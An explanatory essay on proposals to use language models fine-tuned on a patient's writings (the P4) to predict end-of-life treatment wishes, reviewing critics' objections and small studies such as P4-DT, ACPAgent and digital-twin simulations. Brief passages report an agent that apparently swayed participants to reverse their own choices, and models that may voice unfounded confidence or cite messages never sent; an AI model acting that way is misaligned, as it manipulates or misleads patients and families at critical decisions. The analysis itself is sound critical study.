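*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married 26-year-old whose heart stops at home. Doctors revive her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain, and six months later they diagnose a persistent vegetative state. Artificial nutrition and hydration keep her alive. She never wrote an advance directive, and her husband and parents sharply disagree about what she would choose.

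With a PPP, the family could learn what most women of S's age and background would choose. Earp and colleagues want a personalized predictor, the P4, that could use what S wrote and did to predict when she would probably have chosen differently. Rid and Wendler also co-wrote the P4 proposal. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues reported that they were working on a detailed prototype but had not yet completed or formally tested it.

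### What the model would learn and what it would answer

The 2024 paper describes five versions, which developers could combine:

| Version | Training material | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emails, blog and social media posts, health records, transcripts of talks with doctors | Permission to use them |
| 2 | The patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments | The patient's time, before losing capacity |
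| 3 | Choices in experiments that trade one value against another, perhaps as a phone game | The patient's time, before losing capacity |
| 4 | Answers from relatives and friends about the patient's wishes | Their time, usually after the patient has lost capacity |
| 5 | Any of the above, added to a model already trained on population surveys or health records | The population data as well |

The developers would fine-tune an existing language model on these texts. As Earp and colleagues describe it, this mainly changes the last few layers of the model's network, so the model keeps its general language ability while its output becomes more like the patient's. Developers could train the model for more epochs (complete passes through a set of texts) on the most relevant material. For example, they could run ten epochs on S's answers to a medical questionnaire and two on her shopping history,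 so that the questionnaire would influence the model more.

A doctor would then describe S's condition and ask the model what she would want. The model would predict which treatment she would want and how she would want others to decide for her, including how much say her family should have. It would also estimate how certain she would be of these preferences and how strongly she would hold them. For example, a patient might have little preference between treatments but feel strongly that her husband should choose.

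The evidence that this could work came from other fields. A model fine-tuned on the published work of three of the paper's authors picked up their style and arguments, and another produced convincing imitations of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Other models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers from limited information about them. Earp and colleagues admit that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death. The Dennett model is the least relevant example, since imitating how someone sounds is easier than predicting what they would choose.

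### Typical views and unstable answers

The proposal drew fifteen commentaries in the *American Journal of Bioethics* alone, many of them hostile. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worried that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the opinion most common in its original training data. It might still use the patient's favourite phrases, so her family would mistake that opinion for hers.

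Earp and colleagues replied in 2026 that this is a technical problem, which developers can address by choosing how many layers to retrain and for how many epochs. These choices determine how far the patient's own texts outweigh the original training. They argue that only experiments can show how well this works, and quote another commentator, Lukas Meier: "let's build them and find out".

This is a good answer if S wrote about life support and the original training outweighed what she wrote. It doesn't help if she never mentioned the subject, because training on her holiday emails ten times instead of once adds no information about feeding tubes. Version 5 would at least give the model something better to fall back on, people's survey answers about treatment, but for those questions the P4 would then be a PPP. Earp and colleagues had claimed that, with enough personal data, the prediction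 could hold even for a patient who doesn't resemble other people of her background. That seems true only of subjects her data reveal something about. Developers could check how often they do by asking the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and counting how many answers change.

Sharadin, who had earlier compared the PPP to the case of the blue bus, doubts that language models are the right tool. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (2024), he points out that models of the atmosphere also make predictions, but no amount of data would enable them to predict medical preferences. Developers train language models to predict the next word or part of a word, and he sees no reason to expect that skill to carry over to predicting preferences. The comparison goes too far, because people state their preferences in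 words, which language models are trained on. But he is right that being good at prediction in general doesn't show that a model can predict medical preferences.

His other, more serious technical objection is that small changes to a question, such as its punctuation or politeness, can change a model's answer. In one study he cites, models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. S's husband and her mother might get different predictions if they typed the question differently. Starke and Jox add that nobody would rely on a relative whose view on life support depended on how the doctor phrased the question.

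Earp and colleagues accept that the wording of the question matters. They propose systematically testing how to word it, training the staff who ask it, and combining the answers to many versions of it. They note that people are sensitive to wording too.

Combining answers is sensible because it would show the family whether the program answered "refuse" to 38 of 40 phrasings of the question or only 22. Reporting the split would also help with a danger the 2024 paper mentions, that language models can sound confident whether or not they have grounds. But a model that gives the same answer to every phrasing may still be wrong. Sharadin also cites evidence that fine-tuning changes which phrasings work. Since every patient would have a different fine-tuned model, a phrasing that works for one patient could fail for another.

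Sharadin also has a moral objection. Video platforms learn what people like, but their recommendations change it too, and a program rewarded for correct predictions earns more reward if its users become more predictable. This objection is hard to apply to S, who can no longer be influenced by a recommendation, but it would apply to a program that people consulted while they were still well.

### Curated posts and other people's secrets

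Several commentators pointed out that people post a flattering version of their lives on social media. Someone who writes about her courageous aunt's long fight against cancer may not want such a fight for herself. Earp and colleagues answer that the P4 doesn't need social media, since it could use interviews, questionnaires and health records. They add that people also present themselves favourably when they plan their care with a doctor, for instance by playing up religious or family values. And they cite research suggesting that some people express themselves more honestly online, and that these people can be recognised by signs such as more frequent and more emotional posts.

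The comparison with care planning is fair. The research on honest posting is weak support, because it relies on people's own sense that they can be themselves online, and someone can post emotionally about a divorce without having any view on ventilators. If the P4 relied on better data instead, it would be available for fewer people. Most people already have emails and posts, but an interview about treatment preferences requires them to sit down and think about incapacity, which most people without an advance directive have not done. Earp and colleagues hope that an AI interviewer could make this easier.

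The physician Jeffrey Berger asked who should have access to a patient's private correspondence. Earp and colleagues reply that patients have a right to share their own data and could give permission in advance. Hospitals could also run an open model on their own computers, so that no messages would go to a technology company.

This reply, the least complete in the 2026 paper, addresses the concerns about the patient and the company but not those about the other people in the messages. Suppose S's sister once told her about an abortion that their parents don't know about. S can't consent on her sister's behalf, and local computers offer little protection if the parents are at the bedside. Developers could reduce the risk by training the model only on what S wrote herself and restricting it to questions about her treatment, though S may have written about her sister too.

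### Knowing a choice without grasping the reason

Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, which takes experience of her as a person. They also argue that only another autonomous being can fully respect someone's autonomy. On their view, a language model would meet neither requirement even if its predictions were perfect.

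Earp and colleagues see the P4 as a source of information, which they think can be useful without an explanation. If Grandpa wants no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. Doctors already listen to a son who reports that his father told him last month to refuse the ventilator, whether or not the son understands his father's reasons.

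That seems right as far as it goes, and it also answers the claim about autonomous beings, because the people acting on the prediction would be human. Starke and Jox anticipate this and argue that surrogates won't feel free to disregard a program with a better record than theirs, so in practice its prediction will determine the decision. Whether they are right depends on how families and doctors behave, which can't be settled by argument alone.

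Earp and colleagues also suggest that the P4 could give reasons for its predictions. In their example, it reports that John wrote to Jack in June 1990 about Jack's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. John said in the message that he would never want to be kept alive like that. This would be excellent evidence, but a fine-tuned model can't identify the email behind its answer and may cite one that John never sent. The family would have to find the original to be sure, and then they would no longer need the prediction.

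### A prediction that nobody can check

If an AI system wrongly finds a tumour on a scan, a surgeon or a later scan will probably reveal the mistake. Starke and Jox point out that end-of-life decisions can't be checked this way, and that the people who made them have to live with the uncertainty.

Earp and colleagues agree and explain why the problem is hard to solve. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and the patient can't answer now. She may die, or she may recover but have changed through the illness, so that even a clear answer might differ from the one she would have given before. But the same problems apply to relatives' predictions, so it makes sense to compare the available methods with one another. Researchers can test the P4 as they have tested relatives, on scenarios put to people who still have capacity. They can also study people who are close to losing capacity,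 predict their preferences from older data, and compare the predictions with what these people want shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards.

This is enough to show which method is better on average, but choosing in a hypothetical scenario still differs from choosing in a hospital bed, as the 2024 paper acknowledged. Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a program could match everything a patient said at 60 and still be wrong about her at 70. Asking recovered patients introduces another bias, because only survivors can answer, and they often survived because they received the treatment in question.

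The comparison with relatives overlooks the scale at which a P4 could repeat an error. A daughter's wrong guess affects one patient, but a hospital might use the same faulty method for thousands of patients over ten years without any of them correcting it. A hospital that adopted a P4 would need to keep testing it on volunteers who could say whether its predictions were right.

### How much better than relatives?

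In 2024 Earp and colleagues wrote that the P4 would have to be only "somewhat more accurate" than human surrogates, whom they described as barely better than chance. That description understates relatives' average accuracy of 68% if chance means a coin toss, though the stroke study's low kappa supports it. An improvement from 68% to 72% would mean that four more patients in every hundred got the treatment they would have chosen, provided their families followed the prediction.

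Critics thought this was not enough. Ballantyne and Style listed burdens the proposal had left out, including data security, regulation, staff training and the time people would spend creating their models. The bioethicist Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a program used to challenge relatives or settle their disputes should clearly outperform those relatives.

Earp and colleagues partly conceded this point. They now say that the case for the P4 is strongest if it substantially improves accuracy, and they would welcome a formal comparison of costs and benefits. But they maintain that a program no more accurate than relatives could still be worth having. It could answer faster, draw on data from recent weeks, ease relatives' feeling of sole responsibility and help patients who have no one to decide for them. Companies are already developing simulations of individuals, so the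 extra cost might be modest. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

For a patient with nobody to speak for her, matching the average relative would be a gain, although a PPP might provide much of it without using anyone's emails. But S's husband and parents disagree, so the program would be settling a dispute, and by Biller-Andorno's standard the P4 would have to do far better than "somewhat". Cheaper software also wouldn't reduce the costs of consent, security and training, which make up most of the costs Ballantyne and Style listed.

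The 2026 paper also cites a Stanford study in which simulated people scored about 85% on survey questions, and says that 85% would be much better than most relatives. But the 85% is a normalized accuracy, which allows for people's inconsistency in their own answers, while the figures for relatives are raw. The simulations' raw accuracy must be lower, and the questions weren't about treatment.

### The choice she would make or the values she holds

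The bioethicist Ben Schwan asked whether a correct P4 prediction is the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values and commitments. These are usually the same, but they differ for someone who wants to live and needs a drug that doctors can give only through a needle, yet is so afraid of needles that she would refuse it.

Earp and colleagues think the P4 should follow her values. They don't want it to reproduce decisions caused by irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing mood, and they think it would be a mistake to withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient because of her phobia. *The ability to value*, a paper on decision-making capacity, supports their view. It describes a similar patient who understands why he should want the injection and had earlier said he wanted treatment, but whose fear overrides everything else. The paper argues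 that the fear blocks his access to his own values. An unconscious patient also feels no fear of the needle, which makes hers an easy case.

Other cases are harder. Suppose a man has always said he wants to see his grandchildren grow up, but has walked out of every hospital he has entered. A model designed to infer his deeper values could attribute his leaving to fear and recommend months of intensive care, even though his leaving may have been the best evidence of what he could bear. Relatives make the same mistake, but they know they are interpreting him.

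Favoring patients' deeper values over their stated choices also makes the P4 harder to test. Researchers would score it by comparing its predictions with what people say they would choose. But if the P4 is meant to predict what fits a person's values, a mismatch could mean that the model was wrong or that the person was choosing out of fear, and the score can't distinguish the two. Earp and colleagues could let volunteers reconsider their answers after discussing them with someone, and count only the answers they give afterward. Otherwise, any wrong prediction could be defended as a deeper insight into the patient.

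### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, accepts the aim of using evidence about the individual patient but argues that the P4 is the wrong way to do it. If the patient's emails, messages and records contain something that bears directly on the decision, the family would do better to read it. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer based on the habits of people in general, and nobody will be able to tell that it isn't specific to the patient.

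She illustrates this with Alice, who has brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see that it was recent and came from a long, serious conversation. In another version, she never wrote about anything relevant, and the P4 produces a confident statement that she wants to live.

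The third version is the most realistic. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and she often said she agreed. Recently she had told a friend she had doubts, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A model trained on all this would tend to repeat the view that occurred most often. Training for extra epochs on her private messages wouldn't help, because both views appear in private messages from the same months.

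Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search the patient's texts and quote them. The program would split the texts into short passages, keep the date and source of each, and turn each passage into a list of numbers so that it could compare them. A language model would then write one statement in favour of treatment and one against it, and the program would look for the passages most similar to each. The family would see both sets, with links to the originals, and decide for themselves.

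The retriever would be easier to check than a P4, and it would never attribute to Alice something she hadn't said. Marchegiani concedes that it would expose more of Alice's private life, because it quotes real conversations that may mention an affair or a friend's illness, and suggests that an outsider bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

It is less neutral than it looks, though, because sorting the quotations is already a prediction, and the family might not notice that a program had made it. In her sample results, the program lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and a remark that faith is a big part of her life as a sign that she might want it. But many donors would want every chance of survival, and religious people disagree about life support. A technical problem is that programs of this kind often give similar numbers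 to a sentence and its opposite, such as "I want to be kept alive" and "I do not want to be kept alive".

Marchegiani's dilemma also leaves out evidence between the two extremes. A person may never mention life support and yet reveal, over twenty years of messages, that she hated depending on anyone, gave up a good job to keep her independence and visited her paralysed uncle every week with evident dread. No single message settles the matter, but an old friend would draw a conclusion from all of them, and a model might too. Marchegiani grants in a note that whether a model can do this is an empirical question. She adds that the P4's advantage in accuracy would have to be large to make up for its opacity.

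A program could also combine the two designs by making a prediction and then listing the messages that support or contradict it. If the list were empty, the family could discount the prediction. That would answer most of her complaint about misleading families, but it would involve the same intrusion into private messages.

### Whether a prediction can respect autonomy

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, questions what the P4 would achieve even if it worked. He denies that a prediction can respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost capacity, and that respecting autonomy means giving people the treatment they prefer. In a summary for general readers, *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), he allows that such programs could still be worth developing as a way to honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on the people who must decide.

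He argues that if matching a patient's values is enough to respect her autonomy, as the looser view holds, it should be enough for patients who are awake too. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, reasonably assuming that she would approve.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, answer that the conclusion doesn't follow. They argue that when a patient can decide, her decision comes first, and deceiving her undermines it no matter how well the doctor has guessed her values. When she can't, doctors should look to her advance directive and then to the values she held when she could choose. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that following a patient's earlier values respects it more than relying only on other people's view of her interests. They note that ethicists already accept practices that lack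 specific, up-to-date consent, such as broad permission for research on stored tissue and emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

The placebo reply works, but the emergency example doesn't help much, because doctors usually treat an unconscious stranger because it will probably save his life, and they would do so with no idea of his values. According to Marchegiani, Annoni has since replied that correctly identifying a patient's preferences isn't enough, because the patient must have expressed them through an act of self-determination. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, a 2026 conference abstract, similarly argues that even a highly accurate prediction is different from an expression of the person's will.

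A signed refusal has authority because it is a decision. If Annoni is right, a 90% prediction from S's emails lacks that authority and is evidence that her doctors could weigh against her pain or her chances of recovery. Earp and colleagues would probably want the prediction to count for more, but they too describe the P4 as a supplement to human judgment. The two sides might make much the same recommendation for S, for different reasons.

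### Approving the model in advance

Annoni's objection has had the most practical effect on consent. In 2024, Earp and colleagues preferred that patients agree beforehand. If a patient hadn't, the options they listed were to ask the surrogate, use only public information, go ahead regardless, or not use the P4. They took no position on these, beyond following existing law at first. By 2026 they wanted explicit consent, from the patient or a surrogate, for each type of data. A surrogate's consent is awkward in a case like S's, because her husband could release the messages that support him and withhold the others.

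*Beyond presumed autonomy* (Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, 2025), by two critical care doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Florida, proposes that people approve their own model while they still have capacity. In what the doctors call a P4-assisted living will, a person would formally consent to the program and then confirm that the resulting living will fits her values, which may change over time. Ballantyne and Style had earlier made a similar suggestion, that the P4 could fill in a draft advance directive for the person to correct.

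This largely meets Annoni's demand, since signing is an act of self-determination. It also allows the model to be tested on the individual patient. Suppose a woman answers 20 treatment scenarios before seeing the model's predictions, and 17 of them match. Her family would then have an estimate of how accurately the model predicts her choices. The estimate is rough, because a model that gets 17 of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 62% to 97%, but no relative's predictions have been tested even that much.

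A milder form of Marchegiani's dilemma applies here. If the woman has answered 20 scenarios, her family can consult those answers directly, and the model is useful only for situations she didn't consider. Such situations do occur, and ordinary living wills often fail to cover them. But in those cases she has approved a method without seeing its answer, much as a body donor would be approving a chatbot without knowing what it would say.

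Sharadin's worry about influence also applies here, because this patient is awake and reads the program's drafts. If a draft says she would refuse a feeding tube, she may accept it because it sounds reasonable and she has no firm view. Asking for her own answers before showing her the draft would help. The hospital would also have to keep the version of the program she approved, or ask her again when it replaced the underlying model, since the new one might answer differently.

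### Predictions under the best interests standard

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, accept for the sake of argument an implausibly strong version of the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. They argue that even then, the programs could help doctors and families make faster, more accurate and more consistent decisions under the best interests standard. Such decisions are common in intensive care. They call this use a "safe harbour", where developers could resolve technical questions without first winning the argument about autonomy.

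When a man arrives in intensive care unconscious, with no papers and no relatives, nobody claims to be choosing as he would have chosen, so he has little reason to object to a prediction based on what other people want. Knowing that most people in the patient's condition would accept a month on a ventilator might also restrain a doctor who privately thinks such a life is not worth living.

It is less clear what "more accurate" means here. Volunteers can tell researchers what they would choose but not what would be best for them, and the two can differ, as they did for the Swiss respondents who overestimated CPR. Common preferences only partly show what would do this man the most good. The proposal also suits the PPP better than the P4, because the more a hospital knows about a patient's own wishes, the less reason it has to use the best interests standard at all. If the proposal succeeded,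 it would show that hospitals can use predictions responsibly, but not whether a model can learn one person's wishes from her emails.

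## Tests of models that learn one person's choices

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can learn a patient's wishes from her emails. Researchers have tried an easier version, in which a person makes some treatment choices and the model predicts the next ones. Earp and colleagues had listed such choices among the possible training material for the P4.

### P4-DT and its twelve pairs

P4-DT, a prototype described in August 2026, asks people to work through medical dilemmas and explain their choices. A language model receives these answers in its instructions, with no fine-tuning, and predicts what that person would choose in new dilemmas. In a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, the model correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices. The surrogates correctly predicted 55.0% on their own and 61.7% when they could see the model's output.

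With only 12 pairs, these percentages are less precise than they look. If every pair faced the same number of questions, the smallest total that produces all three figures is 60, or five questions per pair. On that assumption, the results and their 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true accuracies that fit the data) are:

| Who predicted | Correct out of 60 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
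|---|---|---|---|
| P4-DT | 49 | 81.7% | 70% to 89% |
| Surrogates alone | 33 | 55.0% | 42% to 67% |
| Surrogates shown P4-DT's output | 37 | 61.7% | 49% to 73% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 60 answers as independent. A wife who misunderstands what her husband fears most will probably get several of his five answers wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by a design effect:

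design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. If *m* is 5 and *ρ* is a modest 0.25, the design effect is 2. The 60 answers then carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval for P4-DT widens to 65–92%.

The model's lead over the surrogates is still probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The model got 16 more answers right, a gap of about 27 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 49 points after the adjustment. Surrogates got four more answers right after seeing the model's output, but that gain could easily be luck, since its interval includes zero even without the adjustment.

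These surrogates also did much worse than the 68% average from earlier studies. They may have been unusually poor guessers, or the dilemmas may have been harder than the usual questions about coma and resuscitation. A larger trial would be needed to show whether P4-DT still does better than relatives who score 68%.

Surrogates who had simply copied the model would have matched its 49 correct answers, but they improved by only four. (How much weight they should have given it is a question for the bedside.)

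### ACPAgent: when people come round to the machine's view

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes ACPAgent, named after advance care planning, the process of recording one's wishes for future care. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 tried it in workshops run by a team in Singapore. Most had experience of a life-limiting illness, either their own or a relative's.

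Each participant first chose the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want CPR in each of five scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives arguing over what to do. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants saw its recommendation only after choosing. They said whether they agreed and why, and the program passed their feedback to the model for the next round. The model received only the latest round's answers, so calling the process "training" overstates it.

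The published result is 86.7% agreement, or 65 of 75 decisions, based on what participants said after reading the agent's reasoning. In nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then sided with the agent. The agent matched participants' first choices in 56 of 75 decisions, or 74.7%. The National University of Singapore's medical school is now developing its own version of the P4, and the school's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites 86.7% as an early result.

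The paper lists every participant's choice next to the agent's, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be calculated. It is about 0.50 across all 75 decisions, far higher than for the surrogates in the stroke study, whose kappa never exceeded 0.18. But giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have been right 53 times, three fewer than the agent. This comparison slightly favors the common answer, because it comes from the same 15 people. ACPAgent may therefore have got most of its correct answers from the scenario rather than from what it knew about the person.

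The model showed little sign of learning as it went. Over five rounds, it matched people's first choices 12, 12, 8, 12 and 12 times out of 15, though the scenarios differed too much for a clean comparison. It erred more often toward CPR than against it. It recommended CPR in 13 of the 43 cases in which people had refused it (30%), and recommended against CPR in 6 of the 32 cases in which they had wanted it (19%). With so few cases, the difference could be chance.

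The nine reversals are harder to interpret. One woman said that the agent gave her words for feelings she couldn't express herself. If the participants who switched sides had the same experience, their second answers may reflect their preferences better than their first. But the agent may instead have persuaded them. Another participant complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him more. Sharadin worried that predictors would change the preferences they were supposed to predict, and a score that counts these reversals as successes would give higher marks to predictors that do so. Giving those participants the same scenarios a few weeks later, without the agent, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

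Sim and colleagues built ACPAgent mainly to learn what people would want from such a program, and the conversations are more informative than the score. A widowed mother chose CPR in four of the five scenarios, and the agent matched her first choice in three of the five. She knew CPR seldom works, but she wanted her children to feel that everyone had tried. A question about her children might reveal this reason, but a rating of her tolerance for pain never would. Another woman said that unless the program told her how much she would suffer, she would assume a full recovery and just answer yes. The Swiss respondents who overestimated CPR seem to have made the same assumption.

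### GPT-4 and choices between two treatments

Discrete choice experiments are a more systematic way to learn what patients want. Health economists show each person many pairs of imaginary treatments that differ in a few features, such as survival and cost, and infer from the choices how much each feature matters.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, generated from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, limitations on health and out-of-pocket cost. The researchers gave GPT-4 28 of a patient's answers and had it predict the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers picked the 28 examples at random,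 it was right 69.9% of the time.

GPT-4 scored 53% with five examples, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten, after which the gains levelled off. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. This limits its usefulness, because families are most likely to want help when the options are close.

Cheng and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates. The numbers are similar, but no surrogates took this test. A more basic problem is that the patients all wanted much the same things. The same team's follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), describes the earlier data as homogeneous. GPT-4 could therefore have scored 70% by working out what the average patient wanted, which is what the PPP is meant to do.

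For the follow-up, the team used patients whose preferences differed. They started from a real study of which donor kidneys people on the transplant list would accept and built 605 synthetic patients with a mixed-logit model. In such a model, each patient *i* has personal weights *β* for the features *x* of a treatment, and the value *V* of an option to that patient is the weighted sum:

*V* = *β*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *β*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + *β*ᵢ₃*x*₃

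For the kidneys, the three features were years of normal function, years of low function and the wait for the transplant. The probability that the patient chooses kidney A over kidney B depends on the difference in value:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*_A − *V*_B))

When researchers simulate a patient who chooses A about 73% of the time if A is worth one unit more than B, even a predictor that knew the patient's exact weights would be wrong about 27% of the time on that question. An accuracy of 70% or 80% could be close to the best possible or well short of it, depending on how evenly matched the options were.

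Each synthetic patient made six choices, and GPT-4 predicted one of them from some of the others. It scored 75.5% with one example, 78.2% with three and 80.0% with five. One choice reveals very little about a person, so most of the 75.5% probably came from GPT-4 predicting that people generally want a kidney that works longer and arrives sooner. Learning about the individual accounts for something closer to the 4.5 points gained from four more examples.

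GPT-4 also reported how confident it was, and its average confidence (about 76 out of 100 with one example and 79 with three or five) was close to its accuracy. This is better than critics of the P4 might expect, though an average doesn't show whether the model was less sure of the answers it got wrong. The patients in both experiments were constructed statistically, and neither experiment involved a decision as difficult as one about life support.

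### Where the 85% comes from

The figure that Earp and colleagues cited in defence of the P4 comes from a larger study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to resemble the adult population. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript into a language model's instructions and told the model to answer as that person.

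Participants and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The simulations picked the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. Two weeks later the participants took the survey again and repeated their own answers only 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

normalized accuracy = raw accuracy / the person's own consistency = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

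A score of 1 would mean that the simulation predicts people's answers as well as people repeat their own answers when asked again. The correction is reasonable for judging a simulation, because no simulation can be expected to predict answers that a person gives almost at random.

It doesn't allow a comparison with the 68% for relatives, which is a raw figure. If the patients in those studies were about as consistent as Park's participants, the relatives' normalized accuracy would be 68 / 81.25, or about 84%. The apparent advantage of 17 points almost disappears. (Nobody can calculate the real figure without knowing how often those patients would have repeated their own answers.)

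Comparing the simulations' raw score of 68.85% directly with the relatives' 68% would understate the simulations' performance. The survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would score 27%, while most questions to relatives offered only a choice between accepting and refusing a treatment. On the other hand, relatives had to predict life-and-death decisions, and the simulations answered questions about subjects such as work, religion and politics, some of which had come up in the interview.

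Normalized accuracy is a model's accuracy divided by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers, so it can exceed 100%. Suppose a man is unsure about being put on a ventilator and refuses 80% of the time he is asked, with each answer independent of the last. He repeats his own answer with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A program that always predicts "refuse" is right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 118%. His family would still face a one-in-five chance that the program was wrong.

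### How much the personal data add

Olivier Toubia, a professor of marketing at Columbia University, and his colleagues have tested the same approach with data that other researchers can check. For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), they asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other topics, which took each person about two and a half hours. They then gave a language model each person's answers, except for some they held back, and had it predict those. The predictions of these models, called digital twins, were about 72% accurate, or 88% after normalization.

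These percentages need a different reading from Park's, because for questions with a numerical answer the score gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of possible answers

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%, although its answer was wrong. Even random answers score well by this measure.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a follow-up on which Toubia also worked, checked how much of the twins' accuracy came from knowing the person. The researchers invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, politics and whether to trust a hiring algorithm. They gave the model everything it had on a person, or 14 demographic facts, or nothing:

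| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, which could be chance. The correlation column shows whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that did. The extra data raised this correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

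This is the most discouraging result so far for the P4, because it suggests that a model could be given hundreds of facts about a woman and still predict roughly what anyone of her age, education and religion would say.

Park and colleagues reported more favourable results in a later version of their study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They compared each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation given no information about that person. Simulations built from demographic facts were closer to the generic simulation, agreeing with it on 75% of questions and with the person on only 61%. Simulations built from both interviews and survey answers were closer to the person, agreeing with them on 73% of questions and with the generic simulation on 64%. People agreed with their own earlier answers on 80%.

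In economic games, where participants had to decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger, the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody, however much information they were given. The researchers traced this to the simulations' tendency to make people more rational and self-interested than they are. A model with that tendency might also have trouble predicting the choice of the widow who wanted CPR for her children's sake.

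The studies differ in their models and questions, so the disagreement may have several causes. One likely cause is how close the questions were to what the person had already said. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and enough information to infer the answers to about another 40%. Peng and colleagues deliberately chose questions on new subjects. If that is the explanation, a patient would do better to answer questions about feeding tubes and ventilators than to provide ten years of emails about other things.

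A shorter interview could also work. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A frail person who couldn't answer questions for two hours might manage 25 minutes.

### People change their minds

Park's participants changed nearly a fifth of their answers within two weeks, but a hospital might consult a model that a patient trained years earlier, when she was well.

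*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about end-of-life care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same.

Seriously ill people's preferences are even less stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies and found that in ten, at least half the patients changed their preferences. Patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis influenced these changes. Instability was also associated with the number of times researchers asked, so a single repeat test, like those in the simulation studies, may miss much of it.

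*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important various goals were to them. At least 80% gave stable answers about goals such as staying comfortable, remaining independent and supporting the people close to them. Only 61% gave stable answers about extending life, the goal usually at issue when a family has to decide about a ventilator.

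A simple calculation shows what this does to a predictor. Suppose a program is right about 82% of a person's yes-or-no choices on the day she trains it, and that by the time she needs it she has reversed 30% of them. If the reversals have nothing to do with the program's mistakes, it will match her current choices only 63% of the time:

0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30 ≈ 0.63

When a person's choices change after a model has learned them, some of the model's old mistakes become correct by chance, but many more of its correct answers become wrong. Relatives' knowledge also goes out of date, although a daughter who visits every week may notice that her mother has stopped talking about getting better.

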